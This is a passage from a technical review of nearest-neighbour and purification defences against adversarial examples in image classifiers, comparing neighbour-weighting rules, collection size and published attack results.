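If two parallel planes are 2 apart, so that $r = 1$, and a perturbation has length 0.5, the formula allows gaps of up to 1 in the sample. Because the planes are flat, gaps of 1.41 are still small enough. The nearest image of the right class is then at most $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 1.41^2}$, or about 1.5, away, and the other plane is at least 1.5 away. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell model adversarial training as a method that guarantees the right answer only within a ball of radius 1 around each training image. Such a method needs gaps no larger than 0.87. For manifolds of dimension $k$, it needs at least $2^{k/2}$ times as many images as the nearest-neighbour classifier, or about 1,000 times as many when $k = 20$. *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) builds on this result by training networks on perturbations from the whole Voronoi cell of each training image,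 and reports state-of-the-art robustness on MNIST and competitive results on CIFAR-10.

The guarantee depends on four assumptions: the manifolds of different classes do not touch, every image has one certain label, the stored images are correctly labelled, and the perturbation is shorter than $r$. These assumptions are doubtful for ImageNet, which has separate classes for golden retrievers and labradors even though many photographs would fit either class fairly well.

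Khoury and Hadfield-Menell cite a result by Wang and colleagues that, when labels are uncertain, a K-nearest-neighbour classifier is not robust with a small fixed K, but is robust with a K of the order of $\sqrt{dn\log n}$, for $n$ stored vectors of $d$ numbers. For 1 billion vectors of 256 numbers, this is about 2.3 million neighbours, whereas the defence uses 50. The theorem covers the worst case, so 50 neighbours may still work well in practice, but it does not explain why they would.

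The sample also has to be dense. The number of images needed does not depend on the number of pixels, which helps the defence, but it grows exponentially with the dimension of the manifold. A regular grid of 25 points puts every location in a square with sides of 10 within 1.41 of a grid point. Doing the same in a ten-dimensional cube with sides of 10 takes about 30 billion points. A collection of 50 billion photographs could therefore cover a manifold of a few dimensions closely but leave one with dozens of dimensions almost empty.

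The defence can work without full coverage of the manifolds, because a distant neighbour is good enough if it has the right class. Whether a distant neighbour has the right class depends on the shape of the manifolds. In the two-sphere example of Gilmer and colleagues, a point on the inner sphere is typically 1.41 from other inner points and 1.64 from outer ones, so its nearest neighbour has the right class even though no stored point is close to it. A point on the outer sphere is typically 1.84 from other outer points and 1.64 from inner ones, so its nearest neighbour has the wrong class.

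### Searching by features does not project pixels

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell measure all distances in the same space, where the attacker's perturbation is small. The web-scale defence measures perturbations in pixel space but distances to neighbours between feature vectors of 256 numbers, so the guarantee does not carry over unchanged.

A perturbation that is small in pixel space can be large in feature space, and its direction relative to the natural images can also change. A perturbation perpendicular to the image manifold in pixel space may move the feature vector along the set of natural photographs' feature vectors, towards those of another class. The perturbed image is then off the manifold in pixel space, but its feature vector resembles that of an ordinary photograph from the other class, so a search returns photographs of the wrong class.

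Ilyas and colleagues started from one training photograph and adjusted its pixels until a standard network's last-layer features nearly matched those of an unrelated photograph. The resulting images still tended to look like the starting photograph, but a search on their features would have returned neighbours of the unrelated one. The web-scale defence uses a slightly earlier layer, and the experiment did not limit the change to a relative size of 0.06, so it does not show how easily an attacker could mislead the defence this way.

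Searching by pixels would be the obvious remedy, but it lowers accuracy. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, compared the options on MNIST with K = 75. They measured the average length of perturbation their attack needed to change the result.

| What the search compares | Accuracy on clean digits | Average perturbation needed |
|---|---|---|
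| Pixels | 94.6% | 3.14 |
| Features of an ordinary classifier | 98.7% | 2.11 |
| Features of an autoencoder | 95.1% | 3.07 |

An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images without using labels. The ordinary classifier, without a search, had an accuracy of 98.8% and was fooled by perturbations averaging 1.47, though under a different attack. Searching by the classifier's features thus made it harder to fool with almost no loss of accuracy, while searching by pixels was more robust still but lost four percentage points of accuracy. On photographs, searching by pixels would probably lose far more. Sitawarin and Wagner also caution that their attack probably does not find the smallest perturbations, so the true averages may be lower.

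Zhao and Cho carry out their projection entirely in feature space. They retrieve the input's neighbours, take the set of all weighted averages of the neighbours' feature vectors, and replace the input's vector with one of these averages. They regard this set as a reasonable local approximation to the manifold because such averages often correspond to plausible images. But the set contains feature vectors, not images, and it lies in the wrong region of feature space if the perturbation has already led the search to the wrong neighbours.

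### Whether the classifier is right about the neighbours

Even the last premise can fail. It looks safest because the stored photographs are unperturbed, but the classifier that labels them gets only 76.1% of clean ImageNet photographs right. Averaging over 50 neighbours cancels mistakes that vary from one photograph to the next, but doesn't help when the classifier makes the same mistake on most of them, as it might with two similar breeds of dog.

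Web collections also contain photographs that belong to none of the 1,000 classes, but the classifier still has to spread its probabilities over those classes. Dubey and colleagues found such images among the neighbours, usually with very uncertain predictions. The premise also assumes that nobody has put adversarial images into the collection, which is hard to rule out when the images come from a public site.

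Accuracy on clean images tests the premises about the neighbours and their labels together, because no perturbation is involved. The defence's best accuracy on clean images is 68.1%, so most of the time the neighbours of an unperturbed photograph have the right class and the classifier recognises it. Dubey and colleagues report that even when the labels of an adversarial image's neighbours are wrong, they are generally close to the true one. Such an error is enough for an attacker who wants any wrong label, but usually not for one who wants an objectionable picture to pass as harmless.

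### Projection with generative models

Other defences project images onto a learned model of natural images instead of a stored collection. *PixelDefend* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2017) uses a network that estimates how probable each pixel value is, given the pixels before it. It replaces each pixel value in turn with the most probable one within a small range around it. *Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) uses a generator, a network that turns a short random code into an image. It searches for the code whose image is closest to the received one and passes that image to the classifier. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) adds enough random noise to the received image to mask the perturbation, then uses a network trained to remove noise to clean the image in many small steps.

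All three leave the classifier $f$ unchanged and put a cleaning step $g$ in front of it, so the system computes $f(g(x))$. This hinders attacks that rely on gradients, because $g$ may have no useful derivative or may consist of so many steps that computing one is impractical. If an attack fails for this reason, adversarial images may still exist.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed how to get past such a step with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real cleaning step when computing the output, but replaces it with a simple differentiable function when computing the gradient. Since cleaning is meant to leave an image nearly unchanged, $g(x) \approx x$, the simplest replacement is the identity function:

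$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)), y) \approx \nabla_z L(f(z), y)\,\Big|_{z = g(x)}$$

The attacker cleans the current image, computes the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image, and applies that gradient to the uncleaned one. Suppose $g$ rounds each pixel value to the nearest tenth. A value of 0.37 becomes 0.4, and a tiny change to it has no effect on the output, so the true gradient is zero. BPDA uses the gradient at 0.4 instead. If that gradient points upwards, repeated small steps raise the value past 0.45, where it rounds to 0.5 and the output changes.

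The PixelDefend paper reported that its defence raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 32% to 70% under the strongest attack it tried. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to reduce accuracy to 9% when purification was used without an adversarially trained classifier. Defense-GAN did better, with 55% accuracy on MNIST, but they also found adversarial digits among the images that its generator can produce. Even a perfect projection onto the generator's images would not remove these. Stutz and colleagues summarise the study as finding that adversarial training was the only effective defence among those it examined.

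Nie and colleagues reported that diffusion purification gave an accuracy of about 71% on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, reduced this to about 47% by computing gradients through a shortened version of the noise removal and averaging them over repeated random runs. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2025), in *DiffBreak*, dispute that the method projects onto the natural images at all. They argue that an attack with correct gradients steers the diffusion model itself, so that its output becomes adversarial too.

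Nearest-neighbour search also blocks gradients, because a small change to the image usually leaves the list of neighbours unchanged. Zhao and Cho acknowledge that their retrieval engine's lack of a gradient contributes to the robustness they measured. Sitawarin and Wagner ran into the problem when one of their adversarially trained networks, combined with a neighbour search, at first looked very robust. An attack that used only the predicted labels, and no gradients, then found much shorter perturbations, with an average length of about 2.0 over the first hundred digits.

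The identity function approximates the nearest-neighbour search poorly in pixel space, because the neighbours of a teapot picture are pictures of other teapots and differ from it at almost every pixel. It is a much better approximation in feature space, because the search picks images whose feature vectors are close to the query's. An attacker who has the feature network can therefore ignore the search when computing gradients and push the query's feature vector towards another class.

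## How the neighbours are weighted and combined

The system classifies an image by taking a weighted average of its 50 neighbours' class probabilities. In the 2019 experiments, choosing better weights raised accuracy by up to 4.7 percentage points, with no change to the networks or the collection.

### Three weighting rules

Uniform weighting (UW) gives every neighbour the same weight, $w = 1/K$. This works badly when some neighbours show none of the 1,000 classes. Dubey and colleagues give the example of a slightly perturbed photograph whose fourth-nearest picture in the Flickr collection is irrelevant in this way. The classifier spreads its probability over many classes for such pictures. This harms the combined prediction when the classifier gives slightly more probability to a wrong class, especially if it favours the same wrong class for several pictures. A perfectly even spread would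 add the same amount to every class, leaving their ranking unchanged.

Dubey and colleagues therefore tried two rules that give less weight to neighbours about which the classifier is unsure. CBW-E, where CBW stands for confidence-based weighting, uses the entropy of the neighbour's probabilities, $-\sum_c s_c \log s_c$. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, $\log C$, when the probability is spread evenly over all $C$ classes. The weight is the gap between this maximum and the neighbour's entropy:

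$$w = \left|\log C + \sum_{c=1}^{C} s_c \log s_c\right|$$

With 1,000 classes, it ranges from 0 for a completely undecided prediction to 6.91 for a certain one.

CBW-D measures how far the top class leads the others. It sorts the probabilities from largest to smallest, $\hat{s}_1 \ge \hat{s}_2 \ge \dots$, and adds up the leads of the top class over the next $M$ classes, each raised to the power $P$:

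$$w = \sum_{m=2}^{M+1} \left(\hat{s}_1 - \hat{s}_m\right)^P$$

Dubey and colleagues chose $M = 20$ and $P = 3$ by cross-validation in preliminary experiments. Setting $P = 3$ cubes each lead, so a lead of 0.9 counts eight times as much as a lead of 0.45.

The two rules can treat the same neighbour very differently. These are the weights for three made-up predictions over 1,000 classes:

| The neighbour's probabilities | CBW-E weight | CBW-D weight |
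|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for one class, the rest spread evenly | 5.89 | 14.6 |
| 0.45 for each of two classes, the rest spread evenly | 5.27 | 1.73 |
| 0.01 for each of 100 classes | 2.30 | 0 |

CBW-E gives the neighbour with no clear class 39% of the weight of the clear one, while CBW-D gives it none. CBW-D also cuts a neighbour's weight to about an eighth when it could be either of two classes, such as golden retriever or labrador.

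Both weights depend only on the neighbour's own probabilities, so an operator can compute them in advance and store one extra number per image. Neither accounts for how close the neighbour is to the incoming photograph, so the fiftieth neighbour counts as much as the first if the classifier's predictions for both are equally confident.

### A worked example

Suppose there are four classes, A to D, and the search returns five neighbours. The classifier gives one neighbour the probabilities (0.9, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02), which strongly favour A. It gives each of the other four (0.1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.2), which weakly favour B.

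Under CBW-E, the maximum entropy is $\log 4 = 1.39$. The clear neighbour has an entropy of 0.43, so its weight is 0.96. Each vague neighbour has an entropy of 1.22, so its weight is 0.17. Under CBW-D, $M$ can be at most 3 because only three classes remain after the top one. The clear neighbour's weight is $0.85^3 + 0.87^3 + 0.88^3 = 1.95$, and each vague neighbour's is $0.3^3 + 0.3^3 + 0.4^3 = 0.12$.

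| Rule | Weight of the clear neighbour | Weight of each vague neighbour | Average for A | Average for B | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UW | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.41 | B |
| CBW-E | 0.96 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 0.23 | A |
| CBW-D | 1.95 | 0.12 | 0.74 | 0.14 | A |

If the incoming photograph shows a teapot (class A), and the vague neighbours are cluttered kitchens, the confidence-based rules correct a mistake.

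The same numbers could also come from a photograph of class B. The four vague neighbours may be dim or awkward pictures of the right object, while the clear one shows something else or the classifier confidently mislabels it. UW then gives the right answer and both confidence-based rules get it wrong, because their weights depend on how sure the classifier is about a neighbour, not on whether the neighbour is relevant or its label correct.

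One confidently wrong neighbour can outweigh many vague but correct ones. In this example, it takes three vague neighbours to outvote the clear one under UW, 13 under CBW-E and 36 under CBW-D. With 50 neighbours and CBW-D, two confidently wrong photographs would outvote the other 48 if those were all this vague.

An attacker can exploit this in two ways. One who can influence the search only needs to make it return a few clear photographs of another class. One who can add adversarial images to the collection can rely on the classifier's stored predictions for them, which are likely to be wrong and confident.

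### What the weighting adds to accuracy

With the web collections, the confidence-based rules helped. These are the accuracies that Dubey and colleagues report under the same-network attack, with a relative perturbation size of 0.06 and $K = 50$:

| Collection | UW | CBW-E | CBW-D | Gain from UW to CBW-D (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, 1 billion images | 41.5% | 42.9% | 46.2% | 4.7 |
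| All, 50 billion images | 39.5% | 41.1% | 42.7% | 3.2 |
| ImageNet training set, 1.28 million images | 28.5% | 28.6% | 28.6% | 0.1 |

The ImageNet training set has no irrelevant photographs, since every image belongs to one of the 1,000 classes. The classifier was also trained on these images, so it is probably confident about most of them, which would make their weights nearly equal. That would explain why weighting made almost no difference there. If the tests used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the standard error of each accuracy is about 0.2 points, so a gain of 0.1 points could easily be due to chance, but gains of 3 to 5 points are too large for that.

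Much of the benefit of switching from UW to CBW-D is unrelated to adversarial perturbations. On clean images, the switch raised accuracy by 4.4 points with the All collection and 2.2 points with Targeted. The gains were similar under the other-network attack, at 4.3 points for All and 1.9 for Targeted. All's randomly chosen images probably include more irrelevant ones, which fits its larger gains. Under the same-network attack, however, Targeted gained more than All, and the two collections' different features may also affect the gains.

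CBW-D beat the other rules in every test with a web collection. Part of its lead over CBW-E may come from tuning, since CBW-D has two adjustable parameters and CBW-E has none.

All these results use what Dubey and colleagues call soft combination, which averages the full rows of probabilities. They also tested hard combination, in which each neighbour casts a single weighted vote for its most probable class. Under the same-network attack, the results were:

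| Collection | UW, soft | UW, hard | CBW-D, soft | CBW-D, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, 1 billion images | 41.5% | 41.8% | 46.2% | 43.7% |
| All, 50 billion images | 39.5% | 40.2% | 42.7% | 41.4% |
| ImageNet training set | 28.5% | 29.1% | 28.6% | 29.3% |

With equal weights, hard votes did slightly better in all three collections. With CBW-D, soft combination did better for both web collections, including on clean images (68.1% against 67.3% for Targeted, 67.6% against 64.9% for All). Soft combination with CBW-D counts a neighbour's confidence twice, through its weight and through the size of its top probability, which may be why the two work well together. This does not explain why hard votes did better with equal weights. Dubey and colleagues use soft combination in their main experiments.

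### How many neighbours to use

Dubey and colleagues chose $K = 50$ because accuracy levelled off there. They tested this with CBW-D, under the other-network attack, on Targeted collections of 100 million and 1 billion images, and accuracy was consistently higher with the larger collection. In their supplement, they repeat the experiment with FGSM and the Carlini–Wagner attack, for clean images and for relative perturbation sizes of 0.02, 0.07 and 0.10, and find similar trends.

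The plots in the supplement cover only 10 to 60 neighbours, so they show very little beyond 50 and nothing at several hundred. Looking up more neighbours would take little memory, since 50 rows take up 200 kilobytes at four bytes per probability.

The best $K$ probably also depends on the collection. The fiftieth neighbour is among the closest 0.000005% of images in a collection of 1 billion, but only among the closest 0.004% in the ImageNet training set, where it is likely to be less similar to the query. Dubey and colleagues nevertheless used $K = 50$ for both.

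### Weighting by rank

A later system gives distant neighbours less weight. *Towards flexible perception with visual memory* (Geirhos, Jaini and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that stores the feature vectors and labels of a set of images and labels a new image by its nearest neighbours. The researchers built it because such a store is easy to edit, and they did not test it against adversarial perturbations. Their experiments are still useful here because they compare four weighting rules on ImageNet over a wide range of $K$.

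- Plurality voting gives each neighbour a weight of 1.
- Distance voting uses $w = e^{-d}$, where $d$ is the cosine distance between the neighbour's vector and the query's.
- Softmax voting also uses the distance, but divides it by a temperature of 0.07 first, so the weights fall off much faster.
- Rank voting, their own rule, uses only the neighbour's place in the list: $w = 1/(2 + \text{rank})$.

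Distance voting is almost the same as plurality voting. A neighbour at a distance of 0.5 gets 82% of the weight of one at 0.3, while under softmax voting it gets 6%. Under rank voting with 50 neighbours, counting ranks from 0, the weights fall from 1/2 to 1/51. The ten nearest neighbours then have 57% of the weight, whereas they would have 20% if all 50 were weighted equally.

The results below use features from two networks: DinoV2, which learned from images without labels, and CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. The store is the ImageNet training set.

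| Rule | DinoV2 (ViT-L14), $K$ = 10 | $K$ = 50 | $K$ = 100 | CLIP (ViT-B16), $K$ = 10 | $K$ = 50 | $K$ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 83.2% | 82.1% | 81.4% | 72.8% | 71.7% | 70.5% |
| Distance | 83.3% | 82.2% | 81.5% | 73.1% | 71.9% | 70.6% |
| Softmax | 83.5% | 83.2% | 82.9% | 73.3% | 72.7% | 71.7% |
| Rank | 83.5% | 83.5% | 83.3% | 73.0% | 73.8% | 73.7% |

With the first three rules, accuracy falls as $K$ grows. Geirhos and colleagues measured how often the neighbour at each position has the right label. This rate declines smoothly from the first neighbour to the hundredth, and they attribute the fall in accuracy to the three rules giving distant neighbours more weight than the decline justifies. Rank voting's main advantage is that its accuracy barely depends on $K$. When each rule used its best $K$, rank and softmax voting tied at 83.6% with the large DinoV2 network,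 and rank voting led by only 0.3 points with the large CLIP network.

These figures also suggest that using $K = 50$ slightly lowered the ImageNet collection's accuracy in the 2019 experiments. Under plurality voting, going from 10 neighbours to 50 lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 1.5 points with the five feature networks tested. That drop is far too small to explain why the ImageNet collection was about 20 points less accurate than the web collections on clean images.

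Rank voting would also limit the influence of a confidently wrong neighbour. When $K = 50$, the nearest neighbour has 14% of the total weight, and the next two can outvote it. A single wrong photograph far down the list would have little effect, whereas CBW-D gives it full weight wherever it appears. But if a perturbation has moved the query's feature vector towards another class, the nearest neighbours are the most likely to be wrong, and rank voting relies on them the most. These experiments don't show which effect would be larger under attack.

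Geirhos and colleagues also tried reducing the weight of unreliable neighbours. They queried the store with its own training images and counted how often each stored image contributed to a wrong answer. An image with one such mistake kept 88% of its weight, one with ten kept 16%, and one with 100 kept 2%. With rank voting, this raised accuracy from 83.6% to 84.1%. Deleting the worst images instead gave only 83.7%.

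Unlike CBW-D, this rule would catch a stored photograph that repeatedly gives a confident but wrong prediction. It is harder to apply to a web collection, because the operator needs queries with known labels. If the operator used the 1.28 million ImageNet training images as queries and retrieved 100 neighbours for each, the rule would check at most 128 million stored images, or about 13% of a collection of 1 billion.

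The biggest improvement came from having another model combine the neighbours. Geirhos and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that processes images and text, the query image along with its 50 nearest neighbours and their labels, and asked it for the query's label. It classified 88.5% of the images correctly, compared with 69.6% without the neighbours. A drawback of this method as a defence would be that the model receives the query image itself, including any perturbation.

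### A network that learns the weights

Zhao and Cho retrieve only 5 or 10 neighbours and let training determine how much each one counts. Their network mixes the neighbours' feature vectors and classifies the mixture, whereas the web-scale defence classifies each neighbour first and mixes the predictions. It processes an image $x$ in four steps:

1. A pretrained network $\phi'$ computes a feature vector for the search. The search uses locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts vectors into buckets so that similar ones tend to share a bucket, and returns the $K$ nearest stored images $x'_1, \dots, x'_K$.
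2. A feature network $\phi$ computes vectors for the image and for each neighbour. The network then scores each neighbour against the image, using a matrix $U$ that it has learned: $\beta_k = \phi(x'_k)^\top U \phi(x)$.
3. The softmax function turns the scores into weights $\alpha_k$, which are positive and add up to one. The network uses them to average the neighbours' vectors: $P(x) = \sum_k \alpha_k \phi(x'_k)$.
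4. A final classifier $g$ predicts the class from $P(x)$.

The second and third steps are a form of attention, a common way for a neural network to weight its inputs. The possible weighted averages form the convex hull of the neighbours' vectors. With three neighbours and vectors of two numbers, the hull is a triangle with the neighbours at its corners.

Suppose the neighbours' vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the image's vector is (2, 0), and $U$ leaves vectors unchanged. The scores are 2, 0 and 2, and the weights are 0.47, 0.06 and 0.47. The resulting point, (0.94, 0.53), lies inside the triangle formed by the neighbours' vectors, although the image's vector lies outside it.

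The nearest point of the triangle would be (1, 0), so attention does not compute an exact projection. Zhao and Cho think an exact projection takes too much computation when vectors have hundreds of numbers, so they train $U$ to give the best classification instead. In the first version of their paper, *Retrieval-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Improved Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018), they say they do not claim that the method solves the problem of off-manifold images, because the hull may approximate the manifold better in some places than in others.

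Learned weights have an advantage over CBW-D because they depend on how well each neighbour matches the incoming image, so the network can ignore a clear photograph of an unrelated object. But the perturbed image then affects the weights as well as the choice of neighbours, whereas in the web-scale defence it affects only the choice of neighbours.

### Local mixup and random neighbours

Zhao, Li and Cho presented an earlier version, without special training, in *Retrieval as a defense mechanism against adversarial examples in convolutional neural networks* (February 2018). They tested it on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, using a hidden collection of 100,000 images against an attacker who knew the network's design and parameters.

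| Attack on SVHN | Plain network | 5 neighbours | 10 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 90.5% | 91.9% |
| Iterated FGSM, $\epsilon = 0.01$ | 69.4% | 77.3% | 80.3% |
| Iterated FGSM, $\epsilon = 0.04$ | 8.3% | 44.3% | 40.4% |
| Iterated FGSM, $\epsilon = 0.08$ | 0.4% | 26.4% | 18.4% |

Ten neighbours gave better accuracy than five on clean and slightly perturbed images, but worse accuracy on strongly perturbed ones. Zhao and colleagues also noted that the design assumes the classifier behaves well on any average of nearby training images, and their results indicated that this was not true.

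Zhao and Cho therefore added local mixup, which trains the final classifier on such averages. It adapts mixup, which blends two random training images and their labels. Local mixup instead blends the feature vectors of one image's neighbours, and blends their labels with the same random weights. If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the neighbours' labels are cat, cat and dog, the classifier learns to output 0.8 for cat and 0.2 for dog.

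Local mixup helped most with few neighbours. On CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy from 72.6% to 75.6% with 5 neighbours, and from 79.5% to 80.8% with 10. Under an FGSM attack, the gain was 3.4 points with 5 neighbours and almost nothing with 10. Zhao and Cho suggest that this is because training has to ensure smooth behaviour for every pair of neighbours, and there are 10 pairs with 5 neighbours but 45 with 10. On SVHN, local mixup still added about 5 points with 10 neighbours under a medium-strength FGSM attack.

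Zhao and Cho also tried making the choice of neighbours random. The system retrieves many more images than it needs and picks $K$ of them at random for each query, which takes extra computation. An attacker then cannot predict exactly which neighbours the network will use, but could average gradients over many random choices, as Lee and Kim did against diffusion purification. Zhao and Cho do not report such an attack.

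### Attacks on the retrieval-augmented network

Zhao and Cho test two kinds of attack. In the direct attack, the attacker knows the whole network except for the search and the stored images. In the retrieval attack, the attacker knows the feature network $\phi'$ used for the search and the plain classifier originally trained on top of it, and uses both to compute the perturbation.

The name "retrieval attack" can be misleading, because the attacker does not choose which neighbours the search returns. The attacker tries to make the plain classifier give a wrong answer and hopes that this also disturbs the search. The attack is therefore close to the same-network attack, and weaker than one that deliberately moves the feature vector towards another class.

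Most of the results use a different distance scale from the 2019 paper. For an image $x$ and its perturbed version $\tilde{x}$, Zhao and Cho compute the mean squared change per pixel value:

$$\overline{L_2}(x,\tilde{x}) = \frac{\lVert x-\tilde{x}\rVert_2^2}{\dim(x)\cdot(\max(x)-\min(x))^2}$$

With pixel values from 0 to 1, a value of $10^{-4}$ on this scale means that each pixel value typically changes by 0.01, or about 2.6 steps out of 255. For an image with a root-mean-square value of 0.5, the relative perturbation size is then 0.02. For the same image, a relative size of 0.06 corresponds to $9 \times 10^{-4}$ on this scale, which is larger than any perturbation in the table below.

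The table gives accuracies with 10 neighbours and local mixup under the retrieval attack, at the largest perturbation reported for each method. The DeepFool attack looks for the smallest change to an image that flips a classifier's answer. The ImageNet figures are top-5 accuracies, the share of images whose true class is among the five predicted as most probable.

| Test set | Attack | Mean squared change | Approximate relative size | Plain network | With retrieval |
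|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | None | 0 | 0 | 85.2% | 80.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | $4 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.040 | 4.2% | 33.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Iterated FGSM | $8 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.018 | 2.6% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepFool | $8 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.018 | 0.3% | 71.3% |
| SVHN | None | 0 | 0 | 95.5% | 92.5% |
| SVHN | FGSM | $8 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.057 | 21.6% | 43.5% |
| SVHN | Iterated FGSM | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.028 | 11.2% | 65.5% |
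| SVHN | DeepFool | $2 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.028 | 4.3% | 84.1% |
| ImageNet (top 5) | None | 0 | 0 | 89.0% | 77.7% |
| ImageNet (top 5) | FGSM | $4 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.040 | 11.7% | 14.7% |
| ImageNet (top 5) | Iterated FGSM | $4 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.013 | 1.8% | 17.7% |
| ImageNet (top 5) | DeepFool | $4 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.013 | 0.2% | 35.7% |

The network's strong performance against DeepFool is weak evidence of robustness. DeepFool stops as soon as the plain classifier's answer changes, so its perturbations may be too small to change many of the neighbours. On ImageNet, accuracy under DeepFool was practically the same at all three perturbation sizes, which suggests that the attack had already stopped at the smallest.

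Retrieval protected the ImageNet network much less than the others. Under iterated FGSM, accuracy was 77.3% at a mean squared change of $10^{-5}$, 65.0% at $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and 17.7% at $4 \times 10^{-5}$, so a small increase in the perturbation was enough to break the defence. Under FGSM, it had already fallen to 20.2% at $10^{-4}$. (Zhao and Cho write in their text that accuracy falls from 77.68 to 0.20, which mixes a percentage with a fraction.)

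Zhao and Cho present their results for the direct attack mainly as charts. The retrieval-augmented network did better than the plain one under every attack. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN it was most robust to DeepFool and to the Boundary attack, which uses only the classifier's final answers, and least robust to L-BFGS, which relies on a strong optimiser. On ImageNet, iterated FGSM did more damage than L-BFGS. Zhao and Cho ran L-BFGS and the Boundary attack on only 200 ImageNet photographs because these attacks needed so much computation.

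The direct attack did more damage than the retrieval attack on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but on ImageNet the retrieval attack sometimes did more. This may be because the networks differ. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, Zhao and Cho trained the feature network $\phi$ from scratch, so a perturbation computed on the search network $\phi'$ affects the weights only if it transfers to $\phi$. For ImageNet, they used the same ResNet-18 features for search and weighting, so a perturbation that disturbs the search also disturbs the weights.

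One ImageNet experiment uses the same distance scale as the 2019 paper, with a direct PGD attack limited to a relative size of 0.06 and ordinary top-1 accuracy:

| ResNet-18 on ImageNet | Clean images | Direct PGD attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| With retrieval | 60.2% | 25.9% |
| With retrieval and random choice of neighbours | 60.1% | 28.4% |

Retrieval raised accuracy under attack by nearly 23 points and lowered accuracy on clean images by about 9. Choosing the neighbours at random added another 2.5 points under attack with almost no loss of clean accuracy. It also greatly improved robustness to the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. On ImageNet, however, the randomised version did worse when Zhao and Cho strengthened that attack. They acknowledge that the best defences that clean the input image did better than theirs, and suggest combining the two approaches.

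The network's 25.9% top-1 accuracy under the direct PGD attack, at a relative size of 0.06, may overstate its robustness. The retrieval attack with iterated FGSM reduced its top-5 accuracy to 17.7% with a perturbation only about a fifth as large. The difference between direct and retrieval attacks does not seem to explain this, because Zhao and Cho did not find the retrieval attack more effective than the direct one when they used iterated FGSM on ImageNet. A stronger direct attack would probably have reduced the 25.9% further.

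Dubey and colleagues list the same 25.9% among the results for attackers who do not know about the defence. But the direct attacker knows the attention weights and the final classifier, so it is somewhat stronger than the other attackers in that column. Dubey and colleagues also give the network's clean accuracy as 60.9%, which Zhao and Cho's table lists for a different defence.

The two retrieval defences can be compared most directly when both search the ImageNet training set. With CBW-D and 50 neighbours, the web-scale method correctly classified 47.1% of clean images and 28.6% of images under the same-network attack. The retrieval-augmented network, which used the smaller ResNet-18, reached 60.2% on clean images and 25.9% under attack, or 28.4% with random neighbours. The attacks and the number of neighbours differ, but training the network to use its neighbours seems to recover much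 of the clean accuracy that simple averaging loses. The web-scale method is more accurate on clean images only when it searches a larger collection.

### Better features for the search

Zhao and Cho attribute most of their network's robustness to the search itself. In one example, perturbing a photograph of a fish changed which images the search returned, but most of the new ones still showed fish, sometimes of a different species. They conclude that a more carefully designed feature network would make the defence stronger.

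*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) provides some evidence that adversarially trained features can resist attacks on the query image. The search collection was 15,000 photographs of everyday scenes from MS-COCO. Each query was perturbed to move its feature vector as far as possible from the original, with each pixel value changed by at most 4/255. An adversarially trained version of CLIP returned relevant images for both clean and perturbed queries, while DreamSim, a similarity measure without adversarial training, did so only for clean ones. The comparison consists of example images without accuracy figures, so it doesn't show how much accuracy such features would add to a nearest-neighbour defence.

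## How the size and content of the image collection matter

The search can only return images already in the collection, so Dubey and colleagues measured how accuracy changes with the number of images and with how an operator selects them.

### What each doubling adds

For the size experiment, they built Targeted and All collections of several sizes, from about 1 million images to about 1 billion, and used the ResNet-50 with CBW-D weighting on all of them. Each time a collection doubled in size, accuracy rose by a roughly fixed number of percentage points:

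$$\text{accuracy}(N) \approx a + b \log_2 N$$

Here $N$ is the number of stored images and $b$ is the gain per doubling. The pattern held under the same-network and other-network attacks, and for weak and strong perturbations. Dubey and colleagues report similar trends in their supplement for FGSM and the Carlini–Wagner attack, on clean images and at relative perturbation sizes of 0.02, 0.07 and 0.10.

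A fixed gain per doubling means each extra image adds less than the one before. Adding a million images to a collection of 1 million helps as much as adding a billion to a collection of 1 billion.

Dubey and colleagues plot these results without stating how much accuracy rises with each doubling of the collection, but their tables allow a rough estimate. The Targeted collection of 1 billion images is 781 times as large as the ImageNet training set, which is 9.6 doublings. Accuracy with the larger collection was 21.0 points higher on clean images and 17.6 points higher under the same-network attack. If size explained the whole difference, each doubling would add about 2.2 points on clean images and 1.8 points under attack. The two collections have different sources, so the true gain from size could be larger or smaller.

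### Images chosen by hashtag or at random

Targeted collections gave accuracies 1 to 4 points higher than All collections of the same size. Dubey and colleagues take this as a reason to match the collection to the task, and suggest that future work select images by hashtags or text queries.

Targeted's 4-point lead is smaller than one might expect. The 1 billion Targeted images probably include nearly all the site's images with a matching hashtag, and the site had at least 50 billion images. Matching images would then make up at most about 2% of the site, or about 20 million in a random sample of 1 billion. If only matching images helped, Targeted would have an advantage of 5.6 doublings, worth about 12 points at the rate estimated above. The actual lead corresponds to only about two doublings.

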